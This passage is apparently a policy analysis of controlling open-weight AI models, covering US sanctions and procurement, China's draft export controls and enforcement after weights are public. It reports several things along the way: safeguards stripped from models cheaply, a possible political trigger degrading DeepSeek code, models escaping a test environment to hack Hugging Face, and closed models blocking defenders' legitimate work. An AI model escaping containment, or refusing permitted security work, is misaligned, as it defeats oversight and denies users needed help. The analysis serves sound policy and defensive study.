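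The Tornado Cash precedent, involving a service that hid the path of cryptocurrency payments, also favours the downloader. After imposing sanctions on the service in 2022, the Treasury said that Americans could still copy its open-source code and post it online. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the sanctions could not cover parts of the system that nobody owned or could change. The argument is weaker for published weights, because Moonshot may still hold rights in them.

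Sanctions can work even if these questions remain unsettled. GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code soon after the Treasury announced sanctions and restored it weeks later, after the Treasury clarified the rules. A company with a bank loan and a cautious legal department would probably stop using Kimi the day sanctions were announced.

### How much of the danger depends on origin

An August article from CNAS (2026) describes five evaluations of Chinese open-weight models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre. CAISI found significant security vulnerabilities and answers that closely followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

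The House committees add that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Testers cut its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. The committees also cite breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

These attacks are a reason to worry about powerful open-weight models from any country, because someone could strip the safeguards from an equally capable American model in the same way. American purchasing rules would not have protected the Korean banks, because the attacker chose the model, and hackers could still download Zhipu's weights even if Airbnb replaced Qwen.

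A model's origin matters more when a company relies on what the model produces. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe flaws 19 percent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 percent when told that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the open weights itself, so DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference. It thought the behaviour might be a side effect of political training, and didn't conclude that anyone had planted it. Whether or not the problem was intended, an ordinary test of coding ability would miss it because the test would not mention Tibet.

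The committees also found that a Chinese military cyber training centre had asked for DeepSeek in a July tender, and that major American companies used some of the same model families as the Chinese military. This is weaker evidence of danger, since Chinese military researchers have also built on Meta's Llama, and that doesn't make Llama unsafe for an American hospital to use.

Running a Chinese model in the United States removes most of the risk to users' data, as the committees accept. Testing can reduce the risk of faulty work if testers look for political triggers as well as ordinary mistakes, but it can't rule out triggers they didn't think to try. There is therefore a reasonable case for keeping Chinese models out of a few very sensitive systems, but a much weaker one for excluding them from low-risk uses such as restaurant recommendations.

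### Bans and American alternatives

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that the administration consider banning Chinese open-weight models altogether. He argues that officials can't easily track distillation as it happens. With a ban, they wouldn't have to prove which developers copied what, but the ban would also punish Chinese developers that had copied nothing. Officials would still have to identify Chinese models that American companies had altered and renamed.

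Congress could write a ban that avoids the limits in the emergency powers act. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold the app. The Court's main reason was the data that TikTok collected about Americans. That reasoning would be much weaker for a model that runs on US servers and sends no data to China.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned the government against broad restrictions on open models. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), they argue that open weights create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and applications as well as among model developers. They add that with open weights, customers can keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories have commercial interests in open models. Nvidia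 sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out servers. Still, a company that has its own copy of the weights is harder to lock in to one supplier than a company that rents access.

The argument applies less fully to future models. According to the committees, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can keep using the version it downloaded under the old terms, but the next version may be expensive or unavailable.

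Both sides want better American open models. The committees recommend a national effort to build them, so that companies don't have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). The bill doesn't appear to have become law. Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam already give companies some choice. If one of them matched Qwen on price and quality, many companies would switch to it without being required to.

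### American developers who publish derivatives

For now, an American university can fine-tune Qwen on X-ray reports and publish the weights. It should keep Alibaba's licence notice, name the base model and save a hash of the copy it used. These steps take very little work, and a customer that later has to prove the model's origin will need the information.

The university may still lose users. A hospital that hopes for federal contracts might avoid any descendant of a Chinese model, since it can't know how Congress will define one. Starting again from an American model might cost only about $26,000 in computing, but the university would also have to repeat its medical tests, and each hospital would have to check the new model in its own systems, which could cost far more.

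A strict rule on origin could also favour developers that keep their weights secret. Anyone can compare the university's published weights with Qwen's and establish that its model derives from Qwen. When a company keeps its derivative closed, as Anysphere did with Composer 2, outsiders can examine only the model's answers, which are much weaker evidence. If procurement officers enforce the rule only where evidence is easy to get, they will exclude developers that publish their weights while still buying closed derivatives. To avoid this, they would have to demand the same records from suppliers of closed models and be able to inspect the weights confidentially.

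Sanctions would also affect developers whose licence terms change as they grow. Suppose a start-up builds on a Chinese model whose licence is free until annual revenue reaches $20 million and then requires a separate agreement. If the Treasury blocks the Chinese company before the start-up reaches that figure, the start-up would have to either replace the model or get the Treasury's permission to sign the agreement. A base model with a permanent, unconditional licence avoids this problem, so developers have a reason to check the licence as carefully as the model's test scores.

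## China's draft export controls on AI technology

American restrictions on Chinese models are based on the assumption that Chinese companies will keep publishing them, which now depends partly on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those behind the largest Chinese models. Weights that are already public would stay uncontrolled, and foreigners could keep using Chinese models online. A laboratory would need an export licence to publish a new top model, but the commerce ministry promises to issue these licences automatically.

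### Models, agents and clusters

The ministries plan to add the technologies to an existing two-part list. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), companies may not export technologies in the first part under any circumstances, but may export those in the longer second part subject to restrictions. In practice, this means they need a licence.

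China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) proposes 40 additions to China's export controls in Announcement No. 48, covering AI, biomedicine and solar power. The AI items concern large models, agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), computing clusters and information processing. Rong (荣, 2026) goes through the details in a Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*.

The draft's prohibited AI items include models trained on China's "core data", technology for generating malicious code, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Exporting models trained on "important data" would require a licence. Under Chinese data law, important data is information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health, and core data is the most sensitive part of it.

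Other models and agents would need a licence if they met any one of the tests in the table.

| Technology | Test |
|---|---|
| Model: training compute | At least 10^26 operations |
| Model: size | At least 2 trillion parameters |
| Model: ability | Among the top ten in the world |
| Agent: planning | Handles chains of 20 or more subtasks, divides tasks with 80% accuracy and completes 90% of the subtasks |
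| Agents: teamwork | At least 60 work at once, take no more than twice as long as a single agent and agree 85% of the time |
| Agent: tools | Supports 200 or more outside tools, picks the right one 90% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |

The compute threshold is the same one BIS used in 4E091. Chinese developers will usually reach the size threshold first, because many of their models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K2 has half the parameters that would trigger the control, but training it took only 3 percent of the compute threshold. According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters.

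Unlike the two numbers, the ranking test doesn't go out of date as methods improve. Rong places DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the top ten although it has only 1.6 trillion parameters. But a developer can't be sure of a model's rank before releasing it, and a model can drop out of the top ten within weeks as rivals release better ones. Whether a model meets the test may depend on which ranking the ministry uses and on what date.

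### What counts as an export

Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the Ministry of Commerce's general test for an export is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is therefore an export. A company would get the licence automatically if it used its own overseas cloud, or in other cases where the risk is fairly easy to control.

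Under the draft, access through a programming interface, website, app or online software service is not an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports this. BIS took much the same view until the June order against Anthropic.

The Chinese position is easier to defend as a reading of the word "export", because the weights never leave the company. It also suits the companies, which can earn money from foreign users and cut them off if necessary. It is less convincing as a safety measure. The ministry would restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI, but a foreign hacker could use a hosted Chinese model for the same purpose, and that would not count as an export.

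The ministry also excludes "lightweight" models that run on a user's own device, even though their weights go abroad. Presumably it thinks a model small enough for a phone isn't worth controlling. It didn't say in its answers to reporters how small a model has to be to qualify.

The draft controls could also complicate the use of rented data centres. To run a restricted closed model on chips it rents in Norway, ByteDance may need a Chinese licence for the weights as well as an American one for the chips. How easily it gets the Chinese licence will depend on whether rented servers count as a company's "own cloud".

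### The duty to register

The controls are still a draft, but a duty to register began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final list takes effect. The previous revision took about six months. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* dates the draft of that revision to 2 January 2025, and the ministries issued the final version on 15 July 2025. At the same pace, the new list would appear in late April 2027.

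Until then, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register online if they are:

- transferring ownership of it abroad
- authorising its use abroad, for example by licensing intellectual property
- coming under foreign ownership or control, in the case of a company that holds it in China
- exporting it in some other way for which the ministry has expressly required registration.

The exporter has to identify itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The draft also covers exports that have started but not finished, a point Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Xu added that export control usually doesn't mean a ban.

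The item on foreign control is probably partly a response to Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a company that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to pay at least $2 billion for it. Chinese officials began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. The officials had to use a foreign investment review to stop the sale. The registration duty should alert them to a similar deal before it closes.

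The ministry requires companies to register but mentions no approval, waiting period or grounds for refusal. Its spokesperson said in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (凤凰网, 2026) that the purpose was to learn about demand for exports and guard against possible risks. For now, registration looks more like a notification than a licence, though the ministry may well contact a company that registers a sensitive deal.

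### Before a laboratory publishes new weights

Suppose Moonshot finishes a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and wants to publish the weights. It would have to take these steps:

1. Check the training data. If the model contains core data, Moonshot could not export it at all once the list is final.
2. Check the model against the thresholds. This one is over 2 trillion parameters, so it is restricted. A model that met none of the tests and used no important data could go online without any of this.
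3. Register the release, if it takes place before the list is final. Afterwards, apply for an automatic licence instead.
4. Publish. The ministry does not plan to control technology that has already become public through open-source release or academic papers.

The announcement doesn't list open-source releases among the cases that require registration, but an open licence authorises people abroad to use the model, and developers seem to have treated open releases as requiring registration. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which said on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The process can therefore be quick.

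An automatic licence would save a developer considerable time. To export a restricted technology, a Chinese company normally applies for permission to negotiate, signs a contract and then applies for the licence. The ministry has 30 working days to decide the first application and 15 to decide the second. This procedure makes little sense for a public upload, which has no contract and no particular recipient. The ministry promises that companies can, in most cases, export open-source releases as soon as they file.

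The ministry hasn't said whether it could refuse an "automatic" licence, or what a developer should enter as the recipient when anyone can download the weights. It also hasn't explained what counts as open source. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an easy case because its full weights are available under the permissive MIT licence. But if a licence requires large companies to negotiate separate terms, the public weights may be exempt while each negotiated agreement counts as a new export.

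Updates raise a similar problem. If Moonshot trains its public model further and sends the result privately to a customer in Thailand, the new weights are not public, even though most of the technology in them is. BIS's 4E091 included an allowance for this, based on the amount of additional training, but the Chinese ministry has not mentioned one.

The table compares the two countries' rules for a model that meets one of the Chinese thresholds.

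| Act | United States | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on weights that are already public | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Publishing weights for the first time | Not controlled once published | Export with an automatic licence |
| Sending private weights to an ordinary foreign company | Usually no licence since BIS repealed 4E091 | Export that needs a licence |
| Giving foreigners hosted access | Traditionally not an export, but treated as one in June 2026 | Not an export |

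The main difference is in the second row. Under American law, publishing weights removes them from the scope of the export regulations. The Chinese ministry treats publication itself as an export and exempts only what is already public. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026) makes the same distinction between past and future releases. As long as licences are automatic, developers will hardly notice. But the ministry would have a checkpoint before each major release, which free speech law makes hard to create in the United States. If it later wanted to keep a model in China, it could move open releases to ordinary review without writing a new control.

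### Stated aims and outside readings

The ministry says the AI controls are mainly meant to keep tools for cyberattacks away from malicious groups and to encourage openness and international cooperation. It adds that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

The first reason fits the items on malicious code and software vulnerabilities. It doesn't explain why a company would need ordinary approval to send a large model to one Thai hospital but only an automatic licence to post the same file for everyone, including hackers. It also doesn't explain the concern with foreign takeovers. Those parts make more sense if the aim is to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese technology while Chinese models continue to spread. The state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) is more open about this, citing analysts who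 want to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". Rong also sees the draft as putting technological sovereignty first.

American observers paid more attention to the timing. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said the move showed how fragile the US-China trade truce was and warned of retaliation. Yet PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the two governments were making progress at the time on a system for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. In July, Li (2026) had argued in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that such talks reflected a changing rivalry more than easing tensions, since both governments were tightening control over leading models.

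### Signs that Chinese developers are becoming less open

The draft is milder than some options officials had considered. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described closed-door talks since June between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China, a research firm, thought the talks could change how Chinese companies release weights.

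Some companies have become more cautious about open releases for their own reasons. Baidu published its ERNIE 4.5 models in 2025 but has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. The House committees found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The motive is probably commercial, since a separate agreement lets a developer charge the companies that profit most from its weights.

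However, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published weights for models at or near the top of their ranges. Alibaba had kept its 2025 flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed, so a public version of Qwen3.8-Max is a step towards openness. Developers are not generally retreating from open weights yet, but users can no longer assume that each new model will come with public weights and a simple licence.

### Countries that rely on Chinese weights

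A Chinese retreat from open-weight releases would matter most outside China and the United States. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts the organisations that have published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face since the start of 2025. Fifteen were in China, four in the United States and eight elsewhere. Without the Chinese models, a government that wants to run a large model on its own servers would have far fewer to choose from.

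Price is another reason to rely on them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored the same on a general index of ability in January. A million tokens cost about $1.20 on Kimi and $4.81 on GPT-5.2. A ministry that processes a billion tokens a month would pay about $1,200 for Kimi and $4,810 for GPT-5.2. Because Kimi's weights are public, the ministry could also choose a local host or run the model itself.

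The draft would leave many of these users unaffected, because they build on models far below its size threshold. In 2025, AI Singapore based a version of its SEA-LION model on an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of the threshold. Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and most people who fine-tune models can't afford to work with trillions of parameters. A small model could still need a licence if its developer had trained it on important data, such as sensitive national health records.

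If China stopped publishing its largest models, other countries could keep using the copies they have, but these would become outdated. The hosted versions would remain available, since the ministry doesn't count access as an export. However, a hospital in Jakarta that used them could have to send patients' questions to a company in China and depend on it for the service.

The ministry has promised easier exports for projects between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, and support for developing countries in general. Poorer countries could gain from this, particularly if they need a private model or help installing one. But the policy would also give them a reason to join and to stay on good terms with Beijing, whereas anyone can download public weights without being a member.

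## What can be enforced after weights are public

Neither the US nor the Chinese government can recall a model like Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July 2026. But most people will use the model through a company that downloaded it, and governments can give orders to those companies. How much the orders achieve depends on whether the aim is to keep a model out of ordinary business or away from a few dangerous people.

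### The route of a published file

Moonshot posts its weights on the American site Hugging Face. Other people copy them to mirrors and their own machines, cloud companies sell access to them, and developers build products and derivatives from them.

| Where the file is | Who could receive an order | Possible legal basis | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own page | Moonshot | Chinese law, or the EU's AI Act for models on the EU market | Every copy already downloaded |
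| Repository | Hugging Face | California's marking law from January 2027, or US supply-chain powers | Repositories abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope |
| Mirror or file-sharing network | Anyone identifiable who runs a mirror | The same | Networks with no central operator |
| Private copy | Its owner | No general federal law | Almost everything |
| Host that sells access to the model | American AI and cloud companies | Supply-chain powers, limits on helping weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence | Hosts abroad |
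| Company that rents out machines | American cloud companies | The same | Customers who load the weights themselves |
| Product | The company selling it | Consumer protection law, rules for particular industries, procurement bars | Products whose maker hides the base model or doesn't know it |
| Derivative | Whoever publishes or sells it | Any rule on the base model that extends to descendants | Renamed models that nobody has tested for derivation |

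The supply-chain powers let the Commerce Department ban dealings in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. In June 2024 the department used them to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and, from that September, from updating copies already sold. The department did not penalise people who kept using the software, but it soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded model needs no updates, so a similar order against Moonshot would affect existing users less.

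Such an order could still forbid American companies from hosting Moonshot's models. These powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so a host could invoke the Act's exemption for informational materials, as it could against sanctions. The powers also don't cover a dangerous model from an American developer.

Banning private copies would require a new law. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have banned imports of Chinese models, including open ones, and so could have covered downloads by individuals. It does not appear to have become law.

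### What export law can still control

Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second depends on whether export law can still control anything after publication. It can control several things, though most of them are connected to the weights file rather than the file itself.

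The US can still enforce limits on help from Americans. The EAR restrict some of what Americans do even when no controlled item is involved, including support for military-intelligence services in China and Russia. If an American host learned that a customer using its copy of Kimi K3 worked for Chinese military intelligence, it would need a licence to continue, although the customer could lawfully download the same weights. The rule is sound but narrow, because it depends on what the host knows, and an intelligence officer is unlikely to disclose their employer.

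Private improvements to public weights can also be controlled. If an American company fine-tunes Kimi K3 and keeps the result private, BIS could require a licence before the company sends the new weights to a named foreign buyer. The requirement would matter if the company had added a rare capability, such as chip design. It would matter less if the company had only removed the model's refusals, because a foreign laboratory could do that itself.

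Answers from a hosted model may also count as exports. The Law Reform Institute's test involving controlled military information, which Just Security described, covered closed models, but the legal argument doesn't depend on who holds the weights. If the company running a model is considered the exporter of its answers, an American company hosting Kimi K3 could break the law by giving a foreign customer controlled missile data. When someone in Jakarta runs a private copy, they get the same answer, but no one has exported it.

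The chip rules add another point of control because anyone who serves a large model to the public needs many chips, but these rules have little effect on a user who needs eight chips.

Khawam seems right that usable control points remain, but they all depend on an American company or American goods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that people will get around any single control point and suggests layering controls, including controls on access to inference (running a trained model). Layered controls work well against a foreign company that needs chips, cloud contracts and American customers, but a person who already has the weights and a suitable machine bypasses nearly all of them.

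### Orders to repositories

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that the government test open models, including American ones, and ban those that fail. He argues that a ban would be effective because people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He is answering the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes" and that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

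Peng is roughly right about the speed. At one byte per weight, Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A data centre with a 10-gigabit connection could download it in

(8 × 10^12) ÷ (10 × 10^9) = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. On a 100-megabit home connection it would take 22 hours. Even so, an order that arrived a week after release would come too late to stop anyone who was waiting for the model.

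MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material without stopping every offender. The last comparison is the most useful, because platforms do remove such images on a large scale. But they have advantages that enforcers of a weights ban would lack: almost every country forbids the images, possession is a crime, and matching software detects slightly altered copies, whereas a list of file hashes would miss a slightly altered model.

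A repository could do better by comparing the weights of each upload with those of a few banned models. Because it holds the files, it could use the most reliable derivation tests. Uploaders could respond by encrypting the file or moving to another site. Even then, a ban would make the model harder to find, which might be enough to deter someone with little motivation. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether gating one provider controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". Banning a file that is already on other sites mostly does the latter.

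MacCarthy accepts that offshore facilities are the real gap and proposes cooperating with China to close it. He would give the United States some leverage by making compliance with its safety rules a condition of entry to the American market. China's current draft doesn't go that far, since it doesn't restrict weights once they are public.

### Screening downloaders

A repository could check who is requesting a model instead of removing it. The encryption rules include a mild version of this approach. A site that posts controlled encryption software can show that it took adequate precautions by checking that a foreign request doesn't come from a government's internet address, giving notice of the export controls, and making the downloader confirm that the software isn't for a government user. These steps take little effort, but they stop only people who are honest or careless.

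Blocking whole countries is stricter. In 2019 the software-sharing site GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. Developers there lost access to private projects but could still use most public ones. Blocking Chinese IP addresses from downloading public weights would achieve almost nothing, because Chinese users can use ModelScope or reach an American site through a virtual private network, which hides their location.

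Identity checks go further still, but people can bypass them if recipients are allowed to share the files. Meta has asked people to fill in a form before downloading many of its Llama models, but the licence permits redistribution, and other users have posted copies that require no form. To prevent this, Meta would have to forbid redistribution. A release on those terms would probably no longer count as published under the EAR, and people could no longer freely build on one another's work.

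*Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, published in Just Security, objects that making developers check their customers would destroy the core of open access. It adds that the checks would do little about misuse inside the United States, and that foreign buyers could use intermediaries, as chip smugglers do. Both points are persuasive. A false name is also easier to arrange than a false end user for a shipment of servers, and one applicant who passes the check can give the weights to everyone else.

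The checks would affect honest users most. Much open-source software downloads its components automatically, often on machines with no person present to provide identification. Universities and companies also keep local copies so that their systems still work when the original site is down. If everyone who hosts a copy had to screen users, the duty would cover these institutions as well as a student who shares a fine-tuned model with classmates. Exempting small hosts would spare the student, but people could then use those hosts to share banned files.

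*Just Security* favors assessing each model and restricting the most dangerous ones to vetted researchers. That is a much better plan than screening every download of every model, but it has to be done before the weights are published.

### Making hosts liable

The Trump administration has considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This could mean a penalty for hosting the models at all, which would be a ban based on origin, and a host could avoid it only by dropping the models. It could also mean liability for harm done through the service, which would give the host a reason to prevent the harm and would be better applied to models from any country.

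After a model's weights are public, hosts can enforce more than anyone else. A company that serves Kimi K3 from its own machines can put classifiers in front of the model, keep records, and close the account of a customer who repeatedly asks for ransomware. These protections work even if the model refuses nothing. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also points to the firms that provide access, and urges the government to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims.

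The essay *Responsibility follows control* compares AI with drink-driving law. States license bars, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. The comparison fits a host that sees its customers' requests much better than it fits a repository like Hugging Face, which can't see what someone does with a file after downloading it. A company that only rents out machines knows who pays the bill, but it would have to look inside the customer's system to learn which model is running, and many customers encrypt their data to prevent that.

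Section 230, a federal statute, shields websites from many civil claims over material that users post, and repositories such as Hugging Face could argue that model weights are such material. A host that runs the model has a weaker argument, since its own machines produce the answers. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal cases, and Congress could write an exception for models.

Very strict liability for hosts could make things worse. Hosted open models are cheap, so an ordinary customer's fees don't pay for much investigation. If one bad customer could bankrupt the host, small hosts would drop powerful open models, and some of their users would run private copies that nobody monitors. A more workable law would protect a host that checks large customers, filters clearly dangerous requests and acts on credible reports, but hold it liable if it ignored those reports.

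Filters can also block legitimate security work. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A host under heavy liability would probably have blocked those requests as well, so the law should accommodate security teams that have identified themselves.

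### When safeguards come off

The House committees found that someone could remove most of the safeguards on a leading open model for a few thousand dollars. Once that person posts the altered weights, everyone else can download a model that no longer refuses for free. MacCarthy describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model altered this way how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't report whether the instructions would have worked.

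A rule that requires a model to refuse dangerous requests protects only against people who don't modify the model. That includes most businesses and casual users, so MacCarthy is right that safeguards shouldn't be left out just because they are easy to remove. But a high refusal rate doesn't justify letting a developer publish a model that would be dangerous if the refusals were removed.

Developers can also try to leave the dangerous knowledge out. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still performed poorly on that subject after further training on 300 million tokens of it. By the formula C = 6ND, this attack takes

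6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

or less than nine hours on one H100, which costs under $20 to rent. Computing was therefore not much of a barrier. The attacker's greater difficulty would be collecting that much relevant text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put into the question, so the method protects best against people who don't already have the right documents. It would be much harder to use against hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it.

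### A company and a private copy

Serving a trillion tokens a day on Kimi K2 takes 7,400 H100s, which would cost more than $10 million a month at $2 per chip-hour. An individual can run a compressed copy of the same model on eight rented H100s for $16 an hour. Smaller models need less hardware. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models require specialised hardware while others run on a personal device.

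A large service is easy to find and has a lot to lose. It advertises, signs contracts, and needs banks, insurers and chip suppliers, any of which may drop it if it breaks the law. Its employees can report it, and its records can be used as evidence. It can also usually switch to another model, so it would lose less from a ban than from a serious penalty. None of this applies to a person who privately runs a model on a laptop to get a single answer.

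Rules for companies therefore work well for some purposes, such as keeping a suspect model away from power stations, protecting customers' data and making a product's maker name its base model. They can also limit a foreign developer's income. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the "stack" around them, meaning the related products and services. American officials can't take back the weights, but they can stop American companies from buying the cloud contracts and support that come with them.

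The same rules do little to stop a terrorist or a criminal hacker, who may need only a few thousand tokens. Governments mostly have to rely instead on ordinary investigation and on defences that work whichever model the attacker used, such as fixing software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### What happened with encryption

The United States has tried to control a published digital file before. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad through the internet. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether he had illegally exported it, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. MIT, which distributed a later version, asked downloaders to confirm that they were in the United States or Canada, but copies still appeared in Europe. In 1997 PGP's makers printed the source code of a new version as books,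 which they could lawfully export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Companies complied, including Netscape, which offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American version had 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger computers.

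The controls thus failed to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to get it, but for several years they kept it out of the software that most foreigners used. This had some value for intelligence agencies that wanted to read ordinary traffic. The government greatly relaxed the rules in 2000, when foreign companies were already selling strong encryption of their own. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened keys left over from the controls, and that attackers could exploit them.

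With published weights, too, companies will probably obey while private copies spread. The comparison with encryption software is less reliable on how easily others can replace a controlled product. A good programmer abroad could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but nobody can derive the weights of Kimi K2 from a research paper, and training a similar model takes millions of dollars' worth of computing. Preventing the first publication of a leading model could therefore delay foreign access for longer than preventing the first publication of PGP could have, unless a foreign laboratory was about to publish something as good.

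Kimi K2 is also far larger than PGP. Printing its trillion weights at one character each would take 200 million pages, with 5,000 characters a page. People can send the file over the internet instead, but they need an expensive machine to run it, whereas PGP ran on a home computer in 1991.

Encryption mainly protected its users, and the government objected that it could no longer listen in. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could lead to the deaths of people who never used the model. A control that stops all but one in a thousand users would have been quite successful against encryption, but it could still fail disastrously against such a model.
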